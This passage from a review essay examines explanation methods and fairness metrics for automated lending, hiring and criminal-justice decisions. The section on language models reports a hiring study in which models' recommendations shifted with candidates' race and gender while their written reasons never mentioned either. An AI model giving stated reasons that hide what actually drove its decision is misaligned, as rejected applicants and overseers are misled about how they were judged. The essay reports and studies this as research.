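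The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. A post-hoc explanation chosen by the bank is weak evidence that the bank acted properly. It may still help an applicant, and it gives a forum a claim to test.

### Impossibility results

Several mathematical results limit how far better methods can resolve these disagreements, though each result applies only under certain conditions.

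*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an attribution reveals how a model would respond to a change in one feature. Suppose a model uses income alone. It gives an applicant who earns £30,000 a default risk of 0.6, and a reference person who earns £60,000 a risk of 0.2. The attribution must assign the whole difference, 0.4, to income, whether the risk falls steadily as income rises or climbs until £35,000 and then falls. The applicant therefore cannot learn from the attribution whether a £3,000 pay rise would lower their predicted risk.

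Their main theorem extends this point to models with many features, for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the person's output and the reference average. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks.

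Now take any two ways in which the output might respond near the applicant, such as rising or falling with income, and any test that uses only the attribution to tell them apart. The theorem states that:

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the test's chance of correctly recognising one behaviour, and sensitivity is its chance of correctly recognising the other, each measured on the model where that chance is lowest. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so the test can do no better than guessing. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the applicant, then adjusts each one far from her so that income gets the same attribution in both.

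The theorem requires a feature that takes more than a few values, a reference group that includes values beyond those close to the applicant's own, and a family of models flexible enough to contain such pairs. Neural networks usually meet these conditions, but the yes-or-no loan rule and linear models do not. For linear models, most attribution methods give the right answer. A lender can also avoid part of the problem by building its model so that a higher income never increases the predicted risk, because the direction of the effect is then known in advance.

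A worst-case result is weak evidence about typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with ten neural networks trained on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test, including tests of whether they could predict if raising a feature would raise the output. On some tabular data, LIME and other local methods did much better, but there was no reliable way to know in advance when they would.

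Correlated features are common in lending because people with low incomes also tend to have high debts relative to income. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of such features can simultaneously reflect the model accurately, stay the same when the lender retrains the model, and place every feature above or below every other. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

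When two features carry much the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another run on the same data may produce an equally good model that relies more on the debt ratio. A feature ranking that is accurate for each model must change between them, so it cannot also be stable unless it treats the two features as tied. In one credit example, SHAP can rank income as the most important feature in about half of 20 training runs and the debt ratio in the other half.

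Caraker and colleagues found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. To fix it, they average the attributions over at least 25 models, which makes the results stable but leaves features that carry the same information tied. The theorem means that a lender's general statement that "income matters most" may depend on a random number used in training. It is about importance across all applicants, so it does not prove that the reasons given to one refused person would change.

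*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers a more hopeful approach to correlated features. It gives an impossibility result for attributions to single features, even in very simple functions, but shows that attributions to groups of features can succeed. For the loan applicant, the explanation would name low income and short tenure together as the reason. It would describe the rule accurately without giving each feature a numerical share.

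Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue more broadly in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model judges different groups by the same criteria, because establishing this requires assumptions about causes as well as data. In their example, two otherwise identical applicants from different groups both get a loan, but the explanations indicate that debt counted more heavily against one of them. An auditor would miss this difference by looking only at who was approved, but could not be sure from the explanations that it was real.

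### Possible answers to these problems

One answer, which Cynthia Rudin argued for in a 2019 article, is to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of black box models that need a separate explanation. A lender using the two-part rule could print it on the refusal letter. The applicant would see that either change would have been enough, and no analyst would have to choose a reference person.

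*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, although the usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments on the German Credit data, a complex model was right 76% of the time and logistic regression, a much simpler method, was right 74% of the time. Even a small loss of accuracy may matter to a large lender, but the lender can weigh it against the benefit of a rule that applicants can read.

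A lender using interpretable models can still choose between them. Suppose one readable rule refuses people with low incomes and short tenures, while another refuses people with low incomes and high card balances. If most low earners with short tenures also have high balances, the two rules may be equally accurate and refuse nearly the same people. An applicant refused under both would learn that her tenure was the problem under one rule and her card balance under the other. Each explanation would be faithful to its model. A few people would get a loan under one rule but not the other, and they would not learn this from either explanation.

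The closest mathematical evidence comes from Caraker and colleagues, who examined Lasso, a method that produces short linear formulas by dropping unneeded inputs. They found that when two inputs are correlated, one gets all the importance and the other gets none. Someone reading the finished formula could not tell that a formula using the other input might have predicted just as well.

An interpretable model can also be part of a badly designed process. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that Rotterdam used until 2021 to select welfare recipients for re-examination. The training data came partly from people whom staff had picked out for investigation, so some groups were probably overrepresented. The city's audit office found that nobody had clear responsibility for the system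 as a whole. Buszydlik and colleagues conclude that several major hazards would have remained even if the city had used an interpretable model.

Another option is to keep the complex model but set the explanation method and the reference group in advance. A regulator could require every lender to use the same version of SHAP and to compare refused applicants with people that lender had recently approved. Lenders could then no longer choose the most convenient comparison after making a decision, and outsiders could compare explanations from different lenders.

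Somebody would still have to choose the standard, and the right choice depends on what the explanation is for. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends filling in absent features from the general population when the aim is to understand the model itself. When the aim is to understand the wider system, it recommends values that fit the person's other characteristics, which avoids impossible combinations. Even with a fixed method, a SHAP value may fail to show whether a pay rise would help, which is the problem Bilodeau and colleagues identified. The lender could also still choose among equally accurate models.

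The third option is to test the model's behaviour directly. For the two-part loan rule, four queries are enough to work out the whole rule. Larger models need many more, but an examiner with a precise question does not have to try every combination. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries could establish whether any of ten features matters near a given point. Their test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect more than 90% of the time, provided the model's output does not change too abruptly. A computer can often run that many queries quickly.

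Direct testing works best when the examiner already knows which factor to test. An examiner who tests for the effect of sex will not discover that the model penalises people for their type of phone. She also needs access to the model, which the deployer or vendor may control. A test result shows how the model behaves, but the bank would still have to justify that behaviour.

Buijsman suggests a fourth approach, in which a person makes the decision and must be able to explain it without referring to the model's output. The software may support the decision, for example by helping the person gather relevant information, but should not replace it. This puts the duty to give reasons on someone who can be questioned. The approach works only if the person really makes the decision. Buijsman describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with the help of software.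 Recruiters with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and performed worse than those with a 75% accurate one. A recruiter who had simply accepted the recommendation could still write a plausible reason afterwards.

### Language models that state their reasons

Large language models create a similar difficulty when employers and recruitment platforms use them to screen applicants. A model can produce a paragraph of reasons with its recommendation, and these reasons look more like a human explanation than a list of Shapley values does. But the model generates them as text, and there is no guarantee that they describe what determined the recommendation.

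In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this in hiring. They gave language models real résumés, changed only the signals of race and gender (mainly the candidate's name), and told the models not to discriminate. In simple tests of this kind, the models showed almost no bias, as earlier researchers had found.

The results changed when Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. The pattern remained when they deleted the language about diversity from one company's description.

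Asking models for reasons before the decision did not reliably prevent bias. In one set of tests, it removed a racial gap of 6 to 9% in three commercial models, but a gap returned when the instructions also included a requirement to be highly selective. Karvonen and Marks then searched the written reasons for mentions of race or gender, by keyword and with another language model, and found none.

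Earlier work had suggested that models trained to reason step by step might report their reasons more faithfully, so the researchers also tested one, Claude 4 Sonnet. It recommended Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11% more often. For 63 résumés, the decision flipped when the demographic signal changed, and the model's reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of them.

This is stronger evidence than a disagreement between two attribution methods. The résumés were otherwise identical, so differences in experience or skills cannot explain a systematic difference between the groups. The stated reasons may still have been partly accurate. They could correctly explain why a candidate was close to the borderline but omit what tipped the decision, which is the part that matters for a rejected candidate with a discrimination claim.

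Karvonen and Marks suggest that faithfulness may depend on the task. If a model needs its written steps to solve a difficult problem, those steps are more likely to reflect how it reached the answer. A model can screen a résumé without written steps, and it can give a respectable reason for almost any decision about a reasonable candidate. If they are right, evidence that a model's reasoning is faithful on mathematics problems would be poor evidence that its reasons for rejecting job applicants are faithful.

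Karvonen and Marks also changed the models internally. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. They compared the average activations for texts about different groups to find the directions that corresponded to race and gender. During screening, they moved each activation to the midpoint between the groups along those directions. The gaps between groups usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%. The change also worked when the only signal of race was membership of a college's alumni group, although they had used other signals to find the directions.

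The repair lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a percentage point in two of the four models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the other two. The experiment is also limited as evidence about explanations. Karvonen and Marks checked the stated reasons in commercial models but edited the internals of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so the two findings come from different systems. They did not include full job descriptions or study a complete hiring process, and models released since then may have smaller or larger gaps.

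Only someone with access to the model's files, usually the vendor, can make internal changes of this kind. An employer could find the bias without knowing anything about the model's internals, by sending the same résumés through its system under different names and comparing the interview rates. In this study, that comparison of groups revealed a difference that nobody could have found by reading the reasons.

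## What fairness metrics measure and why they conflict

The hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks was easy to interpret because the résumés differed only in their signals of race and gender. Real groups of applicants also differ in income, debts and much else, so an auditor comparing how a lender treats two groups must first decide which applicants to include. The auditor could include all applicants, only those who would have repaid, or only those the lender refused. Each choice gives a different fairness metric, and a lender can pass one while failing another.

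### Six metrics and the complaints they answer

Each metric uses a separate confusion matrix for each group. As before, a positive is someone the model flags, here as likely to default. TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives among the group's N members. A model satisfies a metric if the quantity in the middle column is the same in both groups.

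| Metric | Quantity compared | Complaint it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | (TP + FP) / N | The bank refuses a larger share of us. |
| Equal true positive rates | TP / (TP + FN) | Defaulters in the other group get loans more often than defaulters in ours. |
| Equal false positive rates | FP / (FP + TN) | The bank refuses more of our good payers than of theirs. |
| Equal false discovery rates | FP / (TP + FP) | When the bank refuses one of us, it is more often wrong. |
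| Equal false positive shares | FP / N | Any one of us is more likely to suffer a wrongful refusal. |
| Calibration | Share who default at each score | We have to be safer than they are to get the same score. |

In symbols, calibration requires that for every score *s*,

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\ \text{group A}) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\ \text{group B})$$

where *Y* = 1 means that the person defaults.

Three of these metrics divide the same number of wrongly flagged people by different totals. In the invented figures given earlier, the bank wrongly refused 100 of 1,000 applicants. Those 100 people were 12.5% of the 800 who would have repaid, 42% of the 240 whom the bank refused, and 10% of all applicants. A "false positive" figure in a report may be any of the three. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, for example, describes false positives in a welfare model as the share of people incorrectly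 predicted to have done something wrong.

The false discovery rate is one minus the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equal PPVs across groups "predictive parity" and points out that a calibrated score can fail it. Suppose everyone above a 50% risk is flagged. If most flagged people in one group have a risk near 90% and most in the other near 55%, a larger share of flags will be correct in the first group, even though a given score corresponds to the same risk in both.

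### How equal PPVs lead to unequal false positive rates

Suppose a group has a base rate of *p*. The model catches a share of the group's defaulters equal to its true positive rate (TPR), so TP = TPR × *p* × N. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − *p*)N members who would repay gives the false positive rate (FPR):

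$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

Chouldechova published this identity in slightly different notation. It follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any model and for a loan officer working without one.

Suppose a model has a PPV and a TPR of 80% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, one with a base rate of 50% and the other with a base rate of 20%.

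| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Rightly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Share of group flagged | 50% | 20% |
| False positive share | 10% | 4% |

The model catches the same share of defaulters in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. But it wrongly flags one in five good payers in group A and only one in twenty in group B.

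The bank might try to cut A's false positive rate to 5% while still catching 80% of its defaulters. It would then wrongly flag 25 people in A instead of 100. A's PPV would rise to 400/425, or 94%, while B's stayed at 80%. Flags would be wrong for 6% of the people flagged in A and 20% of those flagged in B, so members of B could also complain of unfairness. The bank would also need a more accurate model for group A, because flagging fewer people with the same model usually lets more defaulters through.

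Alternatively, the bank could keep both PPVs at 80% and give up equal true positive rates. With a false positive rate of 5% in A, it would flag 125 people in that group and catch only 100 of its 500 defaulters. Or the bank could instead raise B's false positive rate to 20%, which would make 120 creditworthy people worse off and help nobody in A.

When two groups have the same base rate, a bank cannot use the identity to argue that a gap in their false positive rates was unavoidable, because such a gap means that PPV or TPR differs too. In the earlier example, women and men both had a base rate of 20%, yet the bank wrongly refused a much larger share of the creditworthy women.

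### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that many US courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, was biased against black people. For the analysis, described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later criminal records. It treated any score above 4 out of 10 as a prediction of reoffending, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The base rates below are calculated from ProPublica's counts.

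| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (arrested again) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, emphasised the positive predictive values (PPVs). Among people with a higher-risk score, the chance of rearrest was roughly the same for both races, and if anything slightly greater for black defendants. Both sides' figures were correct. Some critics said ProPublica had set the cut-off too low, but Chouldechova found the error rates still differed substantially at a cut-off of 7.

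The identity also splits the gap in false positive rates into three factors. The rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates accounts for a factor of 1.63. COMPAS flagged 72% of the black defendants who reoffended and 52% of the white defendants who did, which multiplies the ratio by 1.38, and the slightly higher PPV for black defendants multiplies it by 0.85. Northpointe called the disparity a natural consequence of unbiased scoring when groups have different distributions of scores, which fairly describes what happens when one cut-off applies to both groups. But when base rates differ, equal PPVs only guarantee that at least one error rate will differ too. They did not require a gap this large, or that black defendants have the higher false positive rate and white defendants the higher false negative rate.

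### The impossibility theorems

Two theorems, developed at about the same time, showed that the conflict behind the dispute is general. Chouldechova's theorem follows directly from the identity. If base rates differ and PPVs are equal, the two groups cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The one useful exception is a model whose flags are never wrong. Its PPV is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. It may still miss many defaulters, as long as it misses the same share of defaulters in each group.

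Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores instead of yes-or-no flags. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups. In each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 default, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class. People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
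- Balance for the positive class. People who would default have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction, so that everyone's risk is known to be 0 or 1.

The proof is short. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who default. Let *x* be the average score of those who would repay and *y* the average score of those who would default. Then

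$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

If *y* is 0.8 in both groups, good payers have an average score of 0.2 in the group with a 50% base rate and 0.05 in the group with a 20% base rate, as in the worked example. Their average score, *x*, can also be equal in both groups only if the base rate, *p*, is the same or *y* is 1.

When base rates are equal, a score can meet the conditions but won't necessarily do so. Giving everybody the same score would meet them but would be useless for lending. The theorem applies to human judgement as well as software, even if the scorer knows the true risk for every combination of inputs. When base rates differ, statistical parity also conflicts with calibration, and with the two balance conditions combined if the score distinguishes defaulters from good payers at all.

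A second theorem in the paper covers approximate fairness. The closer a score comes to meeting all three conditions, the closer the data must be to equal base rates or perfect prediction. Practitioners seldom need exact equality and would like to know how far the data can be from either case if they tolerate modest violations of the conditions.

### Is approximate fairness attainable?

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that there is considerable room to make error rates and positive predictive values nearly equal across groups. Using a grid of values, they counted the combinations that are mathematically possible when two groups may differ slightly on each metric. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten percentage points. With a five-point tolerance, they found many combinations when base rates differed by less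 than 20 points, and they report that base rates commonly differ by 10 to 15 points.

For a version that uses overall accuracy in place of PPV, they derive a formula. If γ is the tolerance and ε the difference in base rates, the share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates that remain available is

$$\frac{4\gamma}{\varepsilon} - \frac{4\gamma^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With a tolerance of five points and base rates 20 points apart, the figure is 75%. Many of those pairs describe models nobody would want, such as one that is wrong about most people in both groups.

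Bell and colleagues then tested five real datasets. For each prediction task, they checked whether they could select a set of people that satisfied all three metrics within the tolerance without lowering PPV. In data on Taiwanese borrowers, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, such a set existed for any number of people the lender wanted to select. In data from a diabetes questionnaire, with base rates of 90% for women and 45% for men, it existed only when 5 to 10% of people were selected. For one Ukrainian school exam it never existed, although the base rates were just 4% and 11%. Base rates near 50% generally made such a set easier to find.

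These results show that a solution is often mathematically possible, but not that a lender could find it. The search program had data on everyone's outcome when it selected people, while a lender has to choose before anyone has repaid or defaulted.

The amount of room also depends on how accurate the model is. In the worked example, if the bank uses the whole five-point allowance to help group A, with PPVs of 85% in A and 80% in B and true positive rates of 80% and 85%, the false positive rates are still 14% in A and 5% in B. COMPAS is a better case for Bell and colleagues because the base rates were only 12 points apart. With its PPVs unchanged, the false positive rates could have been 26% for black defendants and 21% for white defendants, but only if the tool had caught about 41% of black reoffenders and 46% of white ones. To catch more people while staying within the five-point allowance,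 a county would have needed a more accurate score. A vendor therefore can't use the theorems as a reason not to look for a model with smaller gaps, but a regulator can't assume that one exists.

### Changing the conditions around the decision

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, traces the conflict between fairness metrics to two facts outside the model: an oppressed group more often has the attribute that counts against people, and the decision punishes those who have it. He thinks the search for a better compromise between metrics takes both facts as given. He proposes that housing, education and welfare policies reduce the difference in base rates, and that institutions make an unfavourable prediction less harmful.

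His main example is detention before trial. Several US jurisdictions stopped seeking to detain people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and reoffending did not increase. Other jurisdictions respond to high risk with practical support instead of jail.

Green also argues that a perfect risk score would still recommend detaining a larger share of black defendants, whose higher risk he attributes to past and present discrimination. Such a score would make no errors, so it would satisfy calibration and have equal error rates. In the worked example, a perfect model would flag 500 people in group A and 200 in group B, and only statistical parity would show a difference between the groups. This is an important objection to treating accuracy as the whole of fairness, because the disparity would remain even with more data and better models.

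Green's proposal is less complete as a way around the theorems. Equal base rates would remove the conflict, but a bank cannot equalise its applicants' incomes before deciding on their loans. Softening the consequences makes each error less harmful but does not change the arithmetic. A bank could offer smaller loans instead of refusals, for instance, but somebody would still have to decide who gets them. Green accepts that the standard metrics can be appropriate where neither social hierarchy nor harmful consequences are at issue. In high-stakes lending and criminal justice, both usually are, and decisions have to continue while the reforms are under way.

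### Do the metrics track anyone's welfare?

Another objection is that equalising error rates can harm the people it is supposed to protect. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, so they can differ between groups even when a lender judges everyone accurately and by the same standard. Statisticians call this infra-marginality.

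Suppose a bank knows each applicant's exact risk of default and refuses anyone above 50%. Group A has 500 people with a 60% risk and 500 with a 20% risk. Group B has 100 people with a 60% risk and 900 with a 20% risk. The bank treats people with the same risk identically, but its false positive rate is 33% in A and 5% in B. To bring A's rate down to B's, it would have to lend to 420 of the people in A with a 60% risk. About 250 of them would default, which would damage their credit records and the bank's profits.

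Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore prefer to estimate risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. This can mean using a protected characteristic. Women are less likely to commit violent crimes than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men.

Later work made the objection more formal. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) proves that, for almost every distribution of people and outcomes within a broad mathematical class, any policy with equal true and false positive rates across groups is "strongly Pareto dominated". Roughly, this means there is another policy that everyone whose preferences fall within a wide range would prefer. An expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) reaches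 a similar conclusion about most popular definitions of fairness.

As the example shows, a gap in false positive rates does not prove that the bank applied a harsher standard to group A. But the gap may be a sign that the bank knows too little about group A. Suppose better data divided the 500 people with a 60% risk into 250 with a 95% risk and 250 with a 25% risk. The same threshold would then refuse only the first 250, and A's false positive rate would fall from 33% to 2%. Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise the danger themselves, describing a bank that bases its scores on neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. The scores can be perfectly calibrated while the bank turns away creditworthy people from minority groups in high-risk areas, much as banks did through the illegal practice of redlining.

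Unequal error rates can also mean a real burden. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives longer penalties to defendants classified as high-risk. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures and an extra penalty of 12 months, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than their white counterparts. A court could reasonably ask whether that difference is acceptable, even if it resulted from applying the same threshold to everyone.

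Fairness measures based directly on people's welfare, or utility, also conflict, so a choice between them is still necessary. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that such measures cannot all be satisfied at once. Each aims to make the allocation equally effective for every group, but they scale benefits differently.

### What a passed metric certifies

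A model passes a test of equal false positive rates when, in one set of records, it wrongly flagged about the same share of apparently good payers in each group the auditor compared. This is a fairly narrow finding, and it does not identify who chose to test that metric rather than another.

The result applies only to the groups that were compared. COMPAS had similar PPVs by race, but ProPublica found that 61% of the men COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, against 48% of the women. A judge who read men's and women's scores in the same way would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe sold a version for women, which Broward County did not use. Comparing groups by one characteristic at a time can also hide differences. Suppose equal numbers of black women, black men, white women and white men applied for loans. If the lender refused all the black women and white men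 and nobody else, its refusal rates would be equal by race and by sex.

Testing every combination can leave groups too small to measure reliably. Suppose a group has 20 members who would repay a loan, and the model's underlying false positive rate for such people is 10%. By chance, about 13% of audits would find a rate of 20% or more. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that standard audits often report violations in small groups that are only noise, and miss real disparities in larger ones. Ferrara recommends replacing fixed cut-offs, such as the four-fifths rule in US employment practice, with statistical tests suited to each group's size, and stating when a group is too small for any conclusion.

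Ferrara also describes models that satisfy statistical parity because one input unfairly favours a group and another unfairly disadvantages it, so the two biases cancel out. To detect this, he and his co-authors train a second model to predict people's group from the explanations of the first model's decisions. If it predicts better than chance, they conclude that the first model treats the groups differently. The test detects biases that outcome metrics miss, but it may also respond to ordinary differences in the inputs. If one group has lower incomes, the explanations of its members' scores will look different even when the model applies the same formula to everyone.

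A metric is also only as good as the recorded outcomes it relies on. Arrests, for example, are an imperfect record of offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police in the United States arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, such as drug use. If a flagged person reoffends without being caught, an audit based on arrests will count them as a false positive. Lenders have a related problem because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

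Data processing can also affect fairness metrics. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data raised the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. This distorted the PPVs, which depend on the share of people who reoffend. It hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did. ProPublica's central finding therefore held, but the PPVs Northpointe relied on were less secure.

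Finally, satisfying a metric doesn't justify the way a decision is made. A bank that refused people by tossing a coin would, in a large sample, satisfy statistical parity and have equal true and false positive rates across groups, but refused applicants would not accept that as a justification. The bank would fail the other three metrics in the table only if the groups had different base rates.

### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

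Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks this last limitation undermines the whole debate. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that fairness belongs to the entire system that makes a decision, including the institution, its staff and the people it judges, so an algorithm is the wrong kind of thing to call fair or unfair. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, he argues, courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed, based on a score that was hard to understand or challenge.

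His other main example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether the products predict job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a candidate's video, one product gave the otherwise identical video a much higher score. Such a product could pass a bias audit, and employers would still require applicants for low-paid jobs to perform for it.

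An auditor who examines only a model's own statistics may miss disparities that arise from how people use the model, as happened in Kentucky. After the state introduced a risk score for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. According to research that Narayanan cites, this was because judges in mostly white rural counties responded to the score by releasing more people than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups.

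But researchers discovered the Kentucky disparity by comparing outcomes between groups, as a fairness metric does, using the judges' decisions instead of the model's output. This answers part of Narayanan's criticism, since an auditor can measure refusals, detentions and hires as easily as scores. Comparing groups does not reveal harms that fall on every group alike, such as having no way to appeal, and he is right that these have received less attention because they are harder to express as a disparity.

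Narayanan still sees a use for metrics. He and his textbook co-authors regard them as "at best diagnostics", which can alert people to discrimination but should not serve as targets for a model to meet. On that view, metrics are justified by what they have revealed. Northpointe did not disclose how it calculated its scores, and no defendant could have detected the difference in error rates from his own case. Reporters found it using public records and simple arithmetic. Narayanan also credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with several corrections, though he considers such successes rare. For example, Amazon scrapped its biased résumé screener, and British police changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

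More recently, Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation and tested it for bias before using it. The city reported that the model treated groups more equally than its existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which describes an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, a live pilot then showed that some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system. The city had to measure again to learn how the model behaved in use, which the earlier test had not predicted.

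## Who chooses the target and the meaning of fairness

Amsterdam officials had to choose among several fairness metrics to judge the city's welfare model, and they chose one, the false positive share. The second premise in the case for the tools is that decision-makers do not simply choose their own standard. A lender or city that decides for itself what to predict and what counts as fair can honestly pass its own test, but the people it makes decisions about may have no reason to accept the result.

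### Choices that come before any test

People have to make at least five choices before anyone can calculate an explanation or a metric. The table shows these choices for the bank loan.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | Options for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to automate | The deployer's managers | Software decides, sorts the easy cases, or plays no part |
| What to predict | The vendor, or the deployer's own developers | Default, profit on the loan, or hardship caused by repaying it |
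| Which groups to compare | Developers or auditors, often starting from the characteristics that discrimination law protects | Women and men, but perhaps not parents and non-parents |
| Which metric to use | Developers or auditors | Equal refusal rates, or equal errors among good payers |
| What threshold to set | The deployer's managers | Refuse above a 20% risk, or above 40% |

A deployer that buys a finished product usually accepts the vendor's target too, and the target is often fixed before an auditor arrives. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, call the danger "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, its engineers turn that choice into a technical target, and an audit of the system then lends the choice authority. This can happen even if nobody is hiding anything.

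A company may also present its target as neutral. Facebook's system for delivering job adverts showed a French preschool teaching advert to women 93% of the time and a mechanic's advert to women only 6% of the time, although the employers had not targeted either sex. Meta, Facebook's owner, told the French equalities regulator that its software simply selects the people most interested in an advert, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, treats that defence as itself a choice about fairness. If women have long taken most preschool jobs, software that selects for likely interest will keep showing those jobs to women. The French regulator found the practice discriminatory, as a Dutch human rights body had done earlier in 2025.

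### The health care model that predicted cost

The best-known example of a poorly chosen target comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial product that health systems used to find patients for care management programmes, which offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. The product scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. At the hospital studied, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors individually considered others above the 55th percentile.

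The programme was for people who needed more care, but the model predicted how much each patient would cost the following year. Sick people tend to cost more, and insurers hold good records of costs. However, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' own prejudices. A model that predicted these costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, against 3.8 for white patients.

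An accuracy check compares predictions with the chosen target, so it could not reveal this problem. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The score was well calibrated to cost for both groups, and an auditor who tested for that would have passed it. The Society of Actuaries had also used cost to measure accuracy when it compared ten widely used products, including this one. The bias became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with illness instead of cost.

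To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers tested new targets in a separate experiment and found a smaller effect, though Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute the simulated increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. For that experiment, the researchers trained three models that differed only in their targets and examined the 3% of patients each one scored highest.

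| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

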